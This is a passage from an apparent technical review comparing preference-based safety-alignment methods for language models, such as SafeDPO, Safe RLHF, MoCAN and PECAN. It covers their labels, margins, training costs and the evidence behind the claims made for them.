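SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no multiplier. Each pair of responses in its dataset has a helpfulness preference, and each response has a safety label. According to *BSO* (2026), which proposes a rival method, SafeDPO swaps the two responses if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. It then trains on the reordered pairs with DPO's loss, plus a margin that requires a larger gap between a safe response and an unsafe one. *BSO* objects that the margin is a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

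SafeDPO uses safety labels that are either 0 or 1 (*Suan*, 2026), so it does not require measured costs. People can supply these labels without putting a number on the harm. Verma and colleagues used more cost information than this in their own experiments with PREFINE. SafeDPO does, however, need a label for each response, while PREFINE needs only information about which trajectories are preferred.

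With these labels, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, however much more helpful the unsafe one is and however slight its harm, so they don't set a budget. This pushes the model towards never giving an unsafe response, which is close to what Dai and colleagues wanted before they settled for a limit on the average.

Pairs in which both responses are unsafe are harder to handle. According to *BSO*, SafeDPO leaves them in their original order, so training favours the more helpful of two harmful answers. If the prompt asks how to build a weapon, that could be the answer with better instructions. PreSa's policies needed comparisons between unsafe segments to learn their tasks, but a language model can learn to be helpful from harmless prompts instead.

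The table shows how much training each method involves:

| Method | What developers have to train | What controls the level of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, then the language model with PPO | Budget on average cost |
| C-DPO | The language model, repeatedly as the multiplier changes | Budget |
| MoCAN | The language model once, if reward and cost models exist | Margin over the reference policy |
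| PECAN | Two language models, then a third | Margin over the reference policy |
| SACPO | The language model twice | A multiplier chosen by hand |
| SafeDPO | The language model once | Labels and a safety margin |

A PPO run also needs more computing resources than a DPO run. PPO keeps generating new responses during training, and in Safe RLHF the reward and cost models are each as large as the language model. DPO trains on a fixed dataset and needs only the language model and its reference model. MoCAN keeps only part of this saving, because finding the multiplier required generating and scoring 128,000 responses. The scores can be reused when the margin changes.

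### Newer methods

Some researchers have kept Safe RLHF's separate scores but replaced its limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two such methods. HC-RLHF, from the paper on high-confidence constraints, requires the limit to hold with high probability. RAD compares whole distributions of cost, so many harmless responses are less likely to mask a few very harmful ones than they are in an average. The 2026 paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

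Work on direct methods has concentrated on overfitting. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that DPO, though widely used for safety training, still overfits severely. When the data always favour one response over another, DPO keeps widening the gap between their log ratios. *Suan* describes an earlier remedy, Identity Preference Optimization, which stops the gap from growing without limit. Zhao and colleagues attribute the overfitting to a difference in how well the model understands the two responses in a pair. Their method adjusts how strongly training acts on each response, and they report that it improves safety while keeping general abilities competitive.

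### What the results mean for control

MoCAN and PECAN are the closest thing to a controlled test of whether an explicit cost model helps. Both start from the same language model, solve for the multiplier in the same way and finish with DPO. MoCAN, which uses explicit reward and cost models, did slightly better. Huang and colleagues attribute this to PECAN's log ratios, which were inaccurate measures of helpfulness and safety. PECAN therefore still had estimation error without a cost model, because the models it trained on comparisons were inaccurate. The test isn't perfect, since MoCAN's reward and cost models came from another project.

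In control tasks, the result was the opposite, and PreSa was much safer than the adapted version of Safe RLHF. Both results fit Gong and colleagues' argument that errors in learned costs matter more in long tasks, but neither tests it. An experiment could test this by lengthening the task while keeping the feedback and algorithms the same.

The language-model results also give little evidence that multipliers slow training. MoCAN's multiplier takes almost no time to compute once the responses have scores, while C-DPO has to repeat its training even though it trains directly on preferences. The time savings come from avoiding PPO and repeated runs. All the claims to outperform Safe RLHF come from researchers proposing an alternative, and they tested mainly on Alpaca-7B, which is tiny and outdated by 2026 standards.

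Doing without a budget is also less of a drawback for a chatbot than for a robot. The delivery robot can't avoid risk without losing reward, but a chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and still be helpful on all the others. A near-total ban on harmful answers may therefore reduce its reward only slightly, provided it doesn't start refusing harmless requests.

Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF only on single-turn conversations and left longer ones to future work. When a model carries out a task through a long series of commands, an early mistake changes the situations it meets later, much as it does for the robot. The results from control may therefore be a better guide for such a model than the results on single responses.
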